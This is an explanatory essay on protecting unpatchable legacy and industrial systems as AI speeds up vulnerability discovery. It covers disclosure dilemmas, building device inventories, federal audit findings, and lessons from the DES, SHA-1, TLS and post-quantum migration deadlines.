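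The example assumes that the product gains no new flaws, which is reasonable for a controller whose firmware nobody changes. It also assumes that attackers keep searching at a constant rate and that finding one flaw does not help them find another. This is doubtful, because an attacker who has learned how an old program works will probably find the next flaw faster. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) questions the related belief that code is safe once it has survived for years. The flaws need not be equally hard to find, because the chance of a first find depends only on their combined rate of discovery.

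Nobody knows the true rates, and the tenfold increase is a guess. If few attackers care about the product, making searches easier will not lead to proportionally more of them. Finding a flaw is also only the first step towards an attack. Still, the calculation shows how much an owner can gain by reducing the number of flaws that attackers can reach. If switching off the web server and other unused services puts 15 of the 20 flaws out of reach, the chance that someone finds at least one reachable flaw in the first year, at the faster rate, drops from 86% to 39%.

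### Repair was slowing before the AI surge

Many organisations cannot keep up even when patches exist. CISA's KEV catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, so owners have good reason to fix these first. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had 50% more of these vulnerabilities to patch.

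AI is not the main explanation. Verizon's data run from October 2024 to November 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders who work harder than ever and still fall behind. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied the repair data and sells tools for managing vulnerabilities. However, CyberScoop reports that the data cover more than 13,000 organisations, so a few unusual customers are unlikely to explain the decline.

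Sistany adds that KEV-related detections rose by 78%, to 527 million. The median time to close one held steady at nine days, but the share of KEV flaws that teams left entirely untouched rose from 12% to 16%. Better tools for writing patches would not help much, since most of the patches already existed and the work was in testing and installing them.

### The NCSC's patch wave

On 1 May 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that this workload was about to grow. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote that skilled people using AI can exploit decades of "technical debt", the problems that build up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of durable products. He expected a rush of updates as makers found and fixed these old flaws. In Faghani's terms this is the temporary shock, in which discovery drains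 a large pool of latent flaws.

Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to start with internet-facing systems and work inwards, switch on automatic updates where they can, and prepare to install other updates more often. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency also told them to replace unsupported technology or bring it back into support, especially where outsiders can reach it.

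That is good advice for an office router, which costs little to replace, but it is harder to follow for a controller built into a treatment plant. Bringing a product back into support also requires somebody willing to support it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* describes early access to the strongest AI models, but products without an active vendor gained nothing from it because nobody was using it to fix them.

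Patches can also put old products at risk. An attacker can compare a program before and after an update to work out which flaw the maker removed. Rescorla mentioned rumours of this practice in 2004. If an unsupported older model shares the same code, the attacker can use the new model's patch to find the flaw in the old one. A wave of patches can therefore expose many flaws in products that will not receive them.

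For systems that stay in use, *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends finding out which legacy and industrial systems are on the internet, deciding whether they need to be there, and assuming that attackers will get in somewhere. Britain's NCSC has since made its own advice more urgent. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it told organisations on 1 December 2026 to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. Owners of unpatchable systems can follow only the advice to reduce exposure.

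### Publishing a flaw that nobody will fix

Someone who finds a flaw in an abandoned product has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the flaw lets owners disconnect or replace the device, but it also alerts attackers. In March 2024 a researcher published a flaw in storage devices that D-Link no longer supported. D-Link released no patch and told owners to retire the devices. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within about two weeks.

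Supporters of publication argue that secrecy protects owners only until an attacker finds the same flaw, and that in the meantime owners keep buying and connecting equipment they would otherwise avoid. Opponents can use Rescorla's reasoning that publication makes attacks nearly certain, whereas attackers might never find the flaw on their own. The same disagreement arises when a government finds a flaw it could use for spying. The Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* (2017) notes that the decision to disclose depends partly on how likely someone else is to find and misuse the flaw.

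Current practice is a compromise that works best for supported products. A researcher tells the maker privately and publishes after a deadline, typically 90 days for Google's Project Zero team and 45 for the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for vulnerability reports. The deadline pushes the maker to write a patch. It achieves little if the maker has abandoned the product or gone out of business, and researchers usually publish anyway, with whatever protective steps they can suggest. The official catalogue of vulnerabilities has a tag for flaws in such products, "unsupported when assigned". A maker that still exists may publish its own notice, as Rockwell did for the MicroLogix web server.

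The law does not force makers to reveal flaws much earlier. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required a maker to give a warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, including products it sold before that date. As Sistany points out, a maker that knows about a flaw but has seen no exploitation has no such duty. Its internal list of unfixed flaws is valuable to thieves, who could use it to skip the search for flaws. The list also tends to contain the worst cases, because teams fix the easy flaws first and postpone design flaws such as Rockwell's poorly protected Logix key.

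A few makers publicly disclose that known flaws remain in their products. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, an evaluator can accept an unfixed flaw if exploiting it would take more time and expertise than the certificate assumes an attacker has. Sistany objects that AI reduces the time and expertise needed, and that nobody reopens a certificate merely because attacks have become easier. A buyer who relies on an old certificate may therefore be relying on an outdated estimate of how hard the flaw is to exploit.

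When owners can reduce the risk themselves, for example by switching off a service, the case for a public warning is strong, and it gets stronger as others become more likely to find the same flaw. The finder can leave out the exploit, but this gives less protection than it used to, because naming the faulty component leaves an AI model far less code to search. When no protection exists and the owners are few and known, as with a specialised laboratory instrument, it makes more sense to tell them privately and delay publication until they have replaced it. Private warnings to thousands of water utilities would probably leak too soon for secrecy to be worthwhile.

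### Organisations with the least money and staff

A warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that much of the debate about AI and security concerns companies like Google, which have large security teams and can use new defences quickly. They are more worried about "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

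Murphy and Stone think this neglect was often a reasonable gamble while skilled attackers were scarce, much as Chlipala argues about neglected software. AI makes the gamble worse by lowering the cost of each attack. It also lets attackers produce exploits sooner, so catching up with today's best defenders will not be enough. Murphy and Stone expect many of these organisations to invest in security only after an attack causes serious damage.

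Garfinkel and Dafoe proposed a more hopeful theory in 2019. When both sides spend little, extra spending favours the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but when both spend a great deal, it favours the defender, who can eventually find every flaw in a given system. The defender's advantage depends on being able to remove the flaws it finds. The owner of an unpatchable system cannot gain that advantage by spending more on searching, and would do better to spend the money on replacing the system or on protections around the device.

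Some of the repair data make the gap between rich and poor organisations look smaller than Murphy and Stone suggest. Sistany reports that between 60% and 70% of KEV vulnerabilities are still open after seven days, however mature the organisation's security programme is. Well-resourced organisations evidently struggle in the first week too, but they are more likely to have someone watching the network then, and they can afford to replace equipment that will never be patched. A small utility that waits for an attack before asking for replacement funds may have to run the same controllers through another budget cycle, after attackers have learned that they can be attacked successfully.

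## How do owners find out which unpatchable systems they have?

To find their unpatchable systems, owners need an inventory, which is a maintained record of which systems exist, what software they run, what they connect to and when support ends. Without one, they may overlook a controller that nobody remembers installing, and so fail to replace, disconnect or protect it. In a 2025 survey of 620 IT and security practitioners, only 42% said their organisation had an asset inventory programme, according to IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance* (2025).

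### Building the list

Purchase records, engineering drawings and maintenance logs are the easiest place to start. *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, by Britain's NCSC and partners in six other countries, notes that an organisation probably has much of the information already, in documents, configuration files and its staff's memories. But paperwork misses equipment that arrived inside something else. A packaged boiler often comes with its own controller, for example, but the invoice lists only the boiler. Paperwork also misses changes that a contractor made later and never wrote down.

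Passive monitoring shows which devices are communicating on the network now. A technician sets a network switch to send a copy of its traffic to a listening computer, which identifies the devices exchanging messages and the protocols they use. A device's hardware address can suggest its manufacturer, although CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025) warns that it may identify only the maker of the network card. The listening computer sends nothing, so it is very unlikely to disturb a controller. It will miss devices that send nothing during the monitoring period or that communicate over a serial cable, and the traffic often doesn't include firmware versions.

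In active scanning, a computer sends queries to every address on the network and records the replies. This finds devices that rarely send traffic and can retrieve their model and version, but the NCSC warns that it can overwhelm old devices with little processing power, causing them to slow down, freeze or crash. An old controller may accept only a few connections at once, and its maker may have tested it only with the programs it expected customers to use. A fast scan can take up all of those connections or send a message that the firmware can't handle. Some common scans also break off every connection they open, which can stop the web server on a MicroLogix 1100 controller.

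The NCSC recommends scanning with industrial protocols and with methods that each device's maker has tested, preferably during planned maintenance. The owner should also tell the security team the time and scope of the scan, so that the team doesn't mistake an attacker's scan for the planned one.

Firmware analysis can reveal what software a device contains. An analyst downloads the firmware from the maker's website, or reads it from a memory chip, then unpacks it and searches for version numbers and distinctive pieces of known libraries. The analyst works on a copy, so the plant keeps running. The method can fail if the firmware is encrypted. It is most worthwhile for models the owner has many of, because one analysis covers every unit with the same firmware version.

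Owners also need someone to walk round the site and open the cabinets. CISA recommends a physical inspection alongside the network survey. An inspection can find controllers on serial cables, or a mobile modem that a contractor fitted years ago for remote maintenance. A technician who can visit two pump stations a day would need six working weeks to inspect a utility's 60 stations. Comparing the results of different methods gives the owner specific discrepancies to investigate, such as when the drawings show 14 controllers and the network survey finds 15.

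### Bills of materials

An owner who knows a device's exact model number and firmware version may still not know which components it contains. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the libraries and other components in a program, with their versions. A hardware bill of materials does the same for physical parts.

In 2020 the security company JSOF published 19 flaws, known as Ripple20, in a networking library from Treck, a small US company. Makers of printers, infusion pumps and industrial equipment had built the library into their products, and many of their customers had never heard of Treck. An owner with a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each product could have found the affected ones with a text search. Owners have the same difficulty finding the copies of Java that manufacturers bundle into other products.

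The NCSC suggests asking manufacturers for software bills of materials (SBOMs) and using them to assess a product before buying it. It is too late to do this for old equipment, whose maker may have closed or may never have kept such a list. An analyst can sometimes reconstruct one from the firmware. An SBOM helps only with published flaws, and a device may contain a vulnerable library without using the vulnerable part, so owners still need to check whether an attacker could exploit a match.

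A cryptographic bill of materials lists the encryption algorithms, keys, certificates and protocols that a product uses, and what it uses them for. For example, an entry might show that a controller uses RSA, a common public-key method, to check that new firmware comes from the maker, and that the key is in read-only memory. Passive monitoring would probably miss this, because the controller uses the key only during an update. From the entry, the owner can learn that an attacker with a quantum computer able to break RSA could forge firmware, and that no update can replace the key.

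### Finding the date when support ends

Support dates are scattered across makers' websites, and makers use terms such as "end of life" differently. A committee of the standards consortium OASIS Open is developing OpenEoX, a common format that would let software read these dates. Its milestones include a product's first release, the end of sales and the end of security support, according to OWASP's *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management* (2026). The end of security support matters most for an inventory, because a maker may keep fixing a product for years after it stops selling it. If makers used this format, an inventory program could check every model each night and warn the owner two years before support ended.

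In April 2025, OASIS Open (2025) published a white paper on OpenEoX that listed large makers among the supporters, including Cisco, Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Red Hat. Progress has been slow, however. In July 2025 a committee member was still requesting a template for the interface programs would use to exchange the dates (Hagen, 2025), and in April 2026 OWASP described the framework as still in development.

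Ecma International's *Common Lifecycle Enumeration Specification* (2025) defines a related format, which reached version 1.0 in December 2025. The format also records a component's other names, which helps if a company has renamed a product or sold it under another brand.

Neither format will help much with the oldest equipment. A maker that has gone out of business publishes nothing, and one that discontinued a product ten years ago has little reason to prepare a file for it. For now, owners mostly have to look up support dates by hand, although CISA keeps a list of unsupported edge devices for US federal agencies. CISA, FBI and NCSC advise owners to record a support timeline for every edge device and review the dates regularly.

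### A record for one controller

The record below is for a fictional pump station with a MicroLogix 1100 controller. It gives the facts a manager needs to decide what to do with the controller, and the source of each.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Starts and stops two pumps that fill the Hill Road water tower | Engineering drawing, site visit |
| Software version | Series B, firmware revision 16, web server switched on | Query during planned maintenance |
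| Connections | Control-room computer, by Ethernet; contractor's mobile modem, open to the internet | Passive monitoring, site visit |
| Support end | Discontinued, with no fix for the web-server flaw; treat as unsupported | Maker's website, 1 December 2026 |
| Owner | Water operations manager; the contractor has the only copy of the pump program | Maintenance contract |
| Effect of switching it off | Pumps stop; the tower holds 12 hours' supply, and staff can run the pumps by hand | Test, 14 October 2026 |

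The manager can have the modem unplugged today, because the pumps don't need it, and have the web server switched off. The next step is to get a copy of the pump program from the contractor. The utility can then replace the controller on an ordinary working day, because staff have 12 hours before the tower runs dry and can run the pumps by hand. If the tower held only 40 minutes' supply and the pumps had no manual switch, the manager would need a standby controller before anyone worked on the old one.

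CISA recommends 32 fields for an industrial inventory and ranks 14 of them as high priority, including the device's location, model and network address. None of the 32 records when support ends. The firmware version and the responsible department are only medium priority, and the date of manufacture, which CISA suggests for judging obsolescence, is low. An owner who collected only the high-priority fields would know where a controller is and how to reach it, but would still have to find out whether anyone will patch it. CISA also includes a rating of how critical each device is, but a manager can't tell from a rating of "high" how many hours the town can do without the device.

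### What two federal audits found

In December 2023, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told US civilian agencies to inventory their networked devices, including building controls, sensors and laboratory equipment, by the end of September 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 22 of these agencies. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) reports that by September 2026, two years after the deadline, 15 had established an inventory, 11 were maintaining theirs and 10 had included all the required information, but only seven had done all three.

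These figures imply that three agencies had complete lists but were not maintaining them, and four were maintaining lists that were missing information. A complete list soon goes out of date if nobody maintains it, so CISA wants owners to update the inventory whenever someone adds or removes a device, even in an emergency.

Bureaucracy Times' *Seven Federal Agencies Still Don't Know What's on Their Networks* (2026) reports the reasons the seven agencies gave for not having an inventory. The Department of Agriculture had tested a scanning tool but put it on hold during changes to its infrastructure. Health and Human Services was still comparing products. Labor cited a shortage of resources and more urgent work, and the National Science Foundation cited an office move. Veterans Affairs was setting up a database, and Interior expected to finish in January 2027. Housing and Urban Development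 was installing a new asset-management system, which had already found more than 160 devices that the old one had not reported.

GAO also partly blames OMB, which had issued no updated guidance for fiscal year 2026, so agencies had no clear timetable or strong reason to prioritize the work. GAO recommended that OMB issue the guidance and check that agencies follow it. OMB did not comment.

No agency had reported a waiver, which would let it use a connected device that doesn't meet the security requirements in a 2020 law. This is weak evidence that every device meets them, because an agency that hasn't listed its devices can't know whether it needs a waiver. Earlier reports were unreliable too. In GAO's previous audit, from December 2024, six agencies had reported waivers, but officials at five said they should not have. OMB had not verified any of the reports.

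Bureaucracy Times lists eight categories of information that OMB requires, including the manufacturer, software version and network connections. Like CISA's list of fields, these categories leave out when support ends. An agency could therefore meet every requirement without working out which of its devices are unpatchable.

A second audit, GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), examined how 24 agencies were preparing to move to post-quantum cryptography. It checked whether each agency kept an annual inventory of systems with vulnerable cryptography, had identified the funding to replace it, and was testing the new algorithms. No agency had fully addressed all three practices. Only one had fully addressed any of them, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026).

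Most of the inventories left out some of the agency's most important systems. Some did not record the operating system or listed only some of the vulnerable algorithms. GAO says this was partly because agencies lacked cryptography experts, plans for testing, and processes for building the inventories and estimating costs. FedScoop also cites a lack of automated tools. One department, which GAO did not name, said its unclassified systems alone supported more than four million endpoints (physical or virtual devices on its network).

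GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agencies agreed, two agreed in part, seven took no position, one disagreed with three of its four recommendations, and the Department of the Interior did not respond. The audit covers February 2024 to September 2025. The October report is the public version of a confidential report from that September. Some agencies may have made progress after the audit, particularly since OMB ordered them in June 2026 to draw up migration plans by the end of October.

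The two audits are the best evidence on how long inventories take, but both cover very large organisations. A water utility with a few hundred devices has far fewer to count, though it may have no one assigned to do it.

### Should a complete inventory come first?

MeriTalk's *Federal Post-Quantum Readiness Starts With Visibility, Experts Say* reports that government and industry leaders want agencies to identify their cryptographic assets before algorithms change. Supporters of a complete inventory can point to the 160 devices at Housing and Urban Development, which a risk ranking based on the old list would have left out. Owners also tend to neglect devices they have forgotten, so the missing ones may well be in worse condition than the rest.

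Owners have reason to act on a partial list because a complete one may take years. Riotta's *OT operators urged to map networks or risk major blind spots* reports that analysts consider a full record of an industrial network feasible and necessary, but expect it to be hard to map all of a network that has grown over decades. FedScoop reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, told GAO it had always meant agencies to add detail to their cryptographic inventories each year. The NCSC tells owners to start with systems whose failure would do the most harm, those that outside companies can reconfigure, and those with the most outside connections.

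In an invented example, a utility has 400 devices and needs 18 months to inventory them all. Twelve of its controllers are open to the internet, and staff could find and disconnect them in two weeks. If each exposed controller has a 10% chance of a successful attack per year, the utility should expect 12 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.8 successful attacks if it finishes the inventory before disconnecting them, and about 0.05 if it disconnects them after two weeks. The 10% is a guess, but at any rate of attack, the utility should expect about 39 times as many successful attacks if it waits 18 months instead of two weeks.

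This example's weak point is that it assumes staff can find all twelve. A scan from outside covers only the internet addresses the utility knows it has. A contractor's mobile modem uses a phone company's address, so the scan would miss it. Staff could find the modem by checking phone bills for unexplained SIM cards, asking every contractor how it connects, and opening the cabinets at the most important stations. A first inventory can leave out many devices, but its search for outside connections should be as thorough as possible.

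Staff also need to know what depends on a connection before they cut it. A link that looks unnecessary may carry the reading from a tank at another site. The NCSC asks owners to record what each device needs to work and which other devices depend on it, which takes much less time for 12 controllers than for 400.

On balance, the owner should make the partial list first and act on it before completing the rest. The complete list is still worth having because, when researchers announce a flaw in a common component, an owner without one has to start searching for affected systems at the same time as attackers. CISA also suggests comparing the inventory with the stock of spare parts, which matters for a discontinued controller because the maker may have no more to sell.

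Official targets can lead agencies to put completing an inventory ahead of protecting their devices. An agency could pass OMB's test by filling in every field without disconnecting anything, but would fail if it had listed and disconnected only its 50 most exposed devices. A second target, such as one for the number of unsupported devices still open to the internet, would correct for this.

### Using AI to build the inventory

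AI models could do much of the clerical work. A model can read thousands of scanned purchase orders and recognise that "ML1100", "MicroLogix 1100" and a catalogue number beginning with 1763 all refer to the same product line. It can read the label in a technician's photograph of a cabinet, look up the maker's support notice and draft the record. Models that can reconstruct source code from compiled programs should also help identify old libraries in firmware. Organisations with few security staff and lots of old software would benefit most.

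There is little public evidence on how accurately models do this work. A model may fill in a missing firmware version with a plausible guess, which is worse than leaving it blank, because a blank prompts somebody to check. Each entry should therefore name its source, as in the record above, and a person should confirm the entries for critical devices. A model also can't find a device that appears in no document and sends no traffic. A model allowed to scan the network itself could crash an old controller, so it is safer to give it documents and recorded traffic.

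Attackers can use AI to make their own lists of these systems. Murphy and Stone say that choosing the right target is one of the stages of an attack that used to need skilled people. A model can look for utilities that use a particular controller in public tenders, job advertisements and internet scan results. So an owner who avoids making an inventory for fear of a leak gains little secrecy.

### Protecting the finished list

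The owner's list is nevertheless much more useful to an attacker than one pieced together from public sources. The record for Hill Road lists an open modem, an unfixed flaw and the number of hours before the tower runs dry. An attacker who had the same record for every station could choose those with the smallest reserves. The NCSC calls such a collection "a high-value target" and points out that stolen information about industrial equipment stays useful for longer than information about office computers, because the equipment stays in service for so long. Owners of patchable systems can make part of a stolen list obsolete by installing updates, but owners of unpatchable ones have to replace the device or change what can reach it.

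The NCSC recommends giving access only to people who need the information for their work, requiring a second proof of identity for the most valuable records, and agreeing on contract terms before sharing any information with outside companies. If the plant's own computers are too old to protect the list, the owner may be better off storing it on the office network. The owner could also record the effects of switching off each device in a separate file, so that a thief would have to steal both. Uploading the inventory to an outside AI service gives another company a copy, so the owner should either agree with that company on how it will store the inventory or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

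An attacker could also do harm by changing the list, since an engineer who trusts a false entry may misconfigure the equipment. A log of every change makes tampering easier to detect and reverse. Staff will need the list most urgently during an attack, when the network that holds it may be down or ransomware may have encrypted the list. The owner should keep an offline backup, and a printed copy of each station's record in a locked cabinet at the control room.

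## What do cryptographic migrations teach about deadlines?

An owner who has listed the unpatchable systems still has to decide when to retire each one. Cryptography has the longest record of setting such dates, because engineers have retired several widely used algorithms since the 1990s.

Replacing an algorithm is hard because both ends of a connection have to change. If a bank's server switches to a new algorithm and a shop's card terminal supports only the old one, the shop can't take cards. The bank therefore keeps supporting the old algorithm until the last such terminal is gone. Until then, an attacker who can interfere with a connection may be able to make two modern machines use the old algorithm too.

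### DES and its stopgap

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its keys are 56 bits long, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. That same year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. The government still renewed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES encryption key in 56 hours with a machine that cost under $250,000 to build and tried about 90 billion keys a second. NIST responded in 1999 by limiting DES to legacy systems and recommending Triple DES for everything else. It withdrew DES in May 2005 and gave federal agencies two more years to stop using it. That deadline came almost nine years after the machine found the key. Visa gave shops even longer, until July 2010, to move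 their PIN pads to Triple DES.

Triple DES runs the older DES algorithm three times, encrypting, decrypting and encrypting again, with up to three different keys. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and the result is ordinary DES. A bank could therefore install Triple DES equipment before its partners did and still exchange messages with them.

This compatibility also gave owners little reason to move to the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST published in 2001 as the permanent replacement. Triple DES encrypts data in the same small blocks as DES, and after about 34 gigabytes under one key, repeated blocks start to reveal information. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent used this weakness to recover a website login token in less than two days. NIST allowed new encryption with Triple DES through 2023, 18 years after it withdrew DES, and banks were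 still using Triple DES widely to protect PINs.

### SHA-1 and the browser makers

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Websites relied on it for their certificates, the files that show a browser which key belongs to which site. A company called a certificate authority signs the fingerprint of each certificate. If an attacker can make two certificates with the same fingerprint (a collision), the authority may sign the harmless one, and the attacker can then copy the signature onto the other. Researchers did this in 2008 with MD5, an older hash function.

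In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a way to find SHA-1 collisions in about 2^69 steps. The designers had intended it to take 2^80, or 2,048 times as many. Running 2^69 steps was still impractical, so there was time to plan. NIST told federal agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, then moved the date to the end of 2013.

Most websites were still using SHA-1 in November 2013, when Microsoft announced that Windows would reject SHA-1 website certificates from January 2017. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, barred authorities from issuing new SHA-1 certificates after 31 December 2015. According to Softpedia's *Payments processor blunder revealed, company wants mercy*, browser makers considered ending all support six months early, in mid-2016.

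Google started with warnings in late 2014, when successive versions of Chrome began showing increasingly alarming symbols on sites whose SHA-1 certificates were valid into 2016 or 2017. After the padlock disappeared, site owners had about two years to replace their certificates before they lost their visitors.

Some companies tried to get the dates changed. In autumn 2015 Symantec, a large certificate authority, proposed allowing SHA-1 certificates for another year to help big customers. It dropped the proposal after Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin estimated that a collision would cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. Facebook and Cloudflare then asked for special certificates for old phones. Cloudflare estimated that 37 million people, many of them in poor countries, would otherwise lose access to encrypted sites. Despite this harm, the CA/Browser Forum did not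 change the rule.

Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, Firefox in February, and Microsoft's browsers in May. On 23 February that year, less than two months after the main browser deadline, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first practical collision, a pair of PDF files with the same fingerprint. Other uses of SHA-1 continue, and NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to finish removing it.

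### Worldpay's missed deadline

Worldpay, a British payment processor, forgot to renew some of its SHA-1 certificates before the last permitted day. In February 2016 it asked browser makers, through Symantec, to allow nine more. *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance* (Markham, 2016) put the request to a public mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. More than 10,000 payment terminals would stop working unless Worldpay got new certificates by 28 February, five days after the post.

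Symantec could have created the certificates on its own. But auditors check each certificate authority against the Forum's rules, and browser makers can stop trusting an authority that breaks them. So Symantec wanted Mozilla to promise in advance to accept an audit report that recorded the violation.

More than 200,000 terminals used the affected servers. They came from many manufacturers, some dated from the 1990s, and the technical documentation for some models no longer existed. About 90% would accept a certificate from an old authority that browsers no longer trusted, so using one would not have affected web security. The rest could not process SHA-256, the successor to SHA-1, and trusted only authorities that browsers also trusted.

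Nobody could update those terminals in five days. Tim Hollebeek wrote that vendors could reach perhaps a quarter of their terminals remotely, and that mailing a USB stick to a pizza shop's owner generally doesn't work. Any software change would also need a new security audit. Peter Gutmann suggested, perhaps not entirely seriously, that somebody could install SHA-256 support through a flaw that let outsiders run code on the terminals, if they had one.

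Andrew Ayer opposed the exception because companies would learn from it that they need not take deadlines seriously. Ayer pointed out that Worldpay had revenue of £3.6 billion in 2014 and could send its merchants old-fashioned card imprinters by overnight post. Markham replied that the harm would fall on the merchants. Others noted that if Worldpay had remembered in December, it could have obtained certificates valid for most of 2016 with no special conditions. That is a good argument that nine more certificates would add little danger, but it doesn't address Ayer's point about incentives.

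Markham, Richard Barnes and Kathleen Wilson decided for Mozilla on 24 February. They agreed to the exception on these conditions:

- Symantec could issue SHA-1 certificates only for seven named Worldpay servers.
- It had to record each certificate in a public log and announce it on two mailing lists.
- No certificate could last more than 90 days or beyond 31 December 2016, and any request for renewal had to come two weeks ahead, in public.
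- Each serial number had to include at least 80 random bits.
- Symantec's auditor had to confirm that it had issued no SHA-1 certificates beyond those in the log.
- Any other company had to make its own public request, also two weeks ahead.

The random bits were the main technical protection. To prepare a colliding pair, an attacker has to know exactly what the authority will sign, and nobody can guess 80 random bits.

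Symantec issued seven certificates on 26 February, though SecurityWeek reported that Mozilla had allowed nine. By 1 March Mozilla had added the seven to a list of certificates that Firefox refuses, while the terminals still accepted them. The block list would not have stopped a forged counterpart with a different serial number, as Ayer had warned. Softpedia reported that the other browser makers had refused Worldpay's request, but Markham wrote that he did not know what they had told Symantec.

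Mozilla publicly criticised payment companies for failing to upgrade despite years-old deadlines. Brian Smith, a former Mozilla engineer, thought the exception punished Worldpay's competitors, who had spent money to comply. Smith also pointed out that Firefox did not yet reject SHA-1 certificates issued after the cut-off, because Mozilla had withdrawn a faulty version of that check. So in early 2016, Mozilla's power over Worldpay came from its power over Symantec.

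### First Data's request

Other processors soon needed the same help. In *SHA-1 exception request* (2016), a discussion on the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list, Symantec applied in late September on behalf of First Data, a much larger American processor. First Data told Markham that 300,000 devices needed a SHA-1 certificate. It said it had updated everything under its own control, but that other companies made, sold and maintained most of the terminals.

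First Data could identify and block any terminal that connected. But according to *SHA-1 exception request*, it could not tell which certificate authorities a given terminal trusted, so it did not know which terminals would keep working after a change. An inventory that recorded those authorities would have shown this.

Mozilla granted First Data the exception but required the certificates to expire by 31 December 2016. It said a later date would raise problems of moral hazard and fairness to other companies. First Data had wanted March 2017, and Dean Coclin (2016) of Symantec complained that a smaller processor, TSYS, had been given until 9 February. Mozilla set the earlier deadline for First Data, which had applied later and had more time to prepare.

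First Data also planned to reach merchants who ignored letters. According to *SHA-1 exception request*, from October it would briefly switch its servers to SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, on varying days and times. An old terminal would fail during each switch and then recover, so the shop would learn of the problem while it could still buy a replacement.

The slow replacement also worried Markham because it meant that either First Data had not tried very hard, or it would need up to eighteen months to remove a type of terminal, even one with a major security problem. Anyone who found such a flaw today could use AI to write an exploit much sooner.

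### The postponed deadline for early TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web and payment traffic. Its first version, released in 1999, had a weakness in how it encrypted successive messages, which Gregory Bard had described by 2004. TLS 1.1, which corrected the problem, became available in 2006. In 2011, two researchers demonstrated BEAST, an attack on web browsers that exploited the weakness in the first version.

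In April 2015 the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which the big card companies founded, told merchants and processors to stop using early versions of TLS by 30 June 2016. That December it moved the deadline to 30 June 2018. Stephen Orfei, the council's general manager, said the change was technically simple but merchants, processors and banks had raised many business problems.

Even the later date had an exemption for payment terminals whose operators could show that known attacks would not work on them. This was sensible, because BEAST needs to run a script in the victim's browser and a card terminal has no browser. But this evidence covered only attacks known in 2018.

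Browser makers ended most of the remaining web use of TLS 1.0 and 1.1. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that they would drop both versions in early 2020. Mozilla did so in March 2020, then restored them until the end of June because some government sites with Covid-19 information still needed them. In July Chrome started blocking sites that still relied on them with a full-page warning. The browsers' delay was a few months, compared with two years for the payment industry.

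### The post-quantum deadlines

The next migration is much larger. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and similar methods, which protect most connections and digital signatures. No such computer is known to exist. NIST published three replacement standards in August 2024.

On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed an order to speed up the federal migration. The official record in the Federal Register (2026) lists it as Executive Order 14412, though ExecutiveGov calls it 14409.

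The White House order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) covers agencies' most valuable and most critical systems, except national security systems. These systems must use post-quantum methods for key establishment, in which two machines agree on a secret key, by 31 December 2030, and for digital signatures a year later. Key establishment comes first because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a suitable quantum computer exists, whereas signatures are not at risk until an attacker can forge them.

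The order does not penalize agencies that miss these dates, and it depends on Congress for funding. It puts more pressure on suppliers. Within 180 days (by 19 December 2026), procurement officials must propose a rule that would require certain federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. An agency that can refuse to buy a product has some of the power that browser makers had over websites.

Two days later, OMB's memo *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) turned the order into five phases. Agencies plan and take inventory through 2027, run pilots through 2028, and then migrate their priority systems by the two deadlines. The rest should follow by 2035, depending on risk and on what vendors sell. Vought also told agencies to identify systems that can't support post-quantum cryptography and prioritize them for replacement or decommissioning. This instruction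 is useful because agencies often leave their hardest cases until last.

Under the memo, new software should also read its choice of algorithm from a configuration file, to make the next migration easier. An administrator could then change the algorithm without waiting for a new version. If Worldpay's terminals had been built this way and had already included SHA-256, changing a setting might have been enough, at least on the terminals Worldpay could reach.

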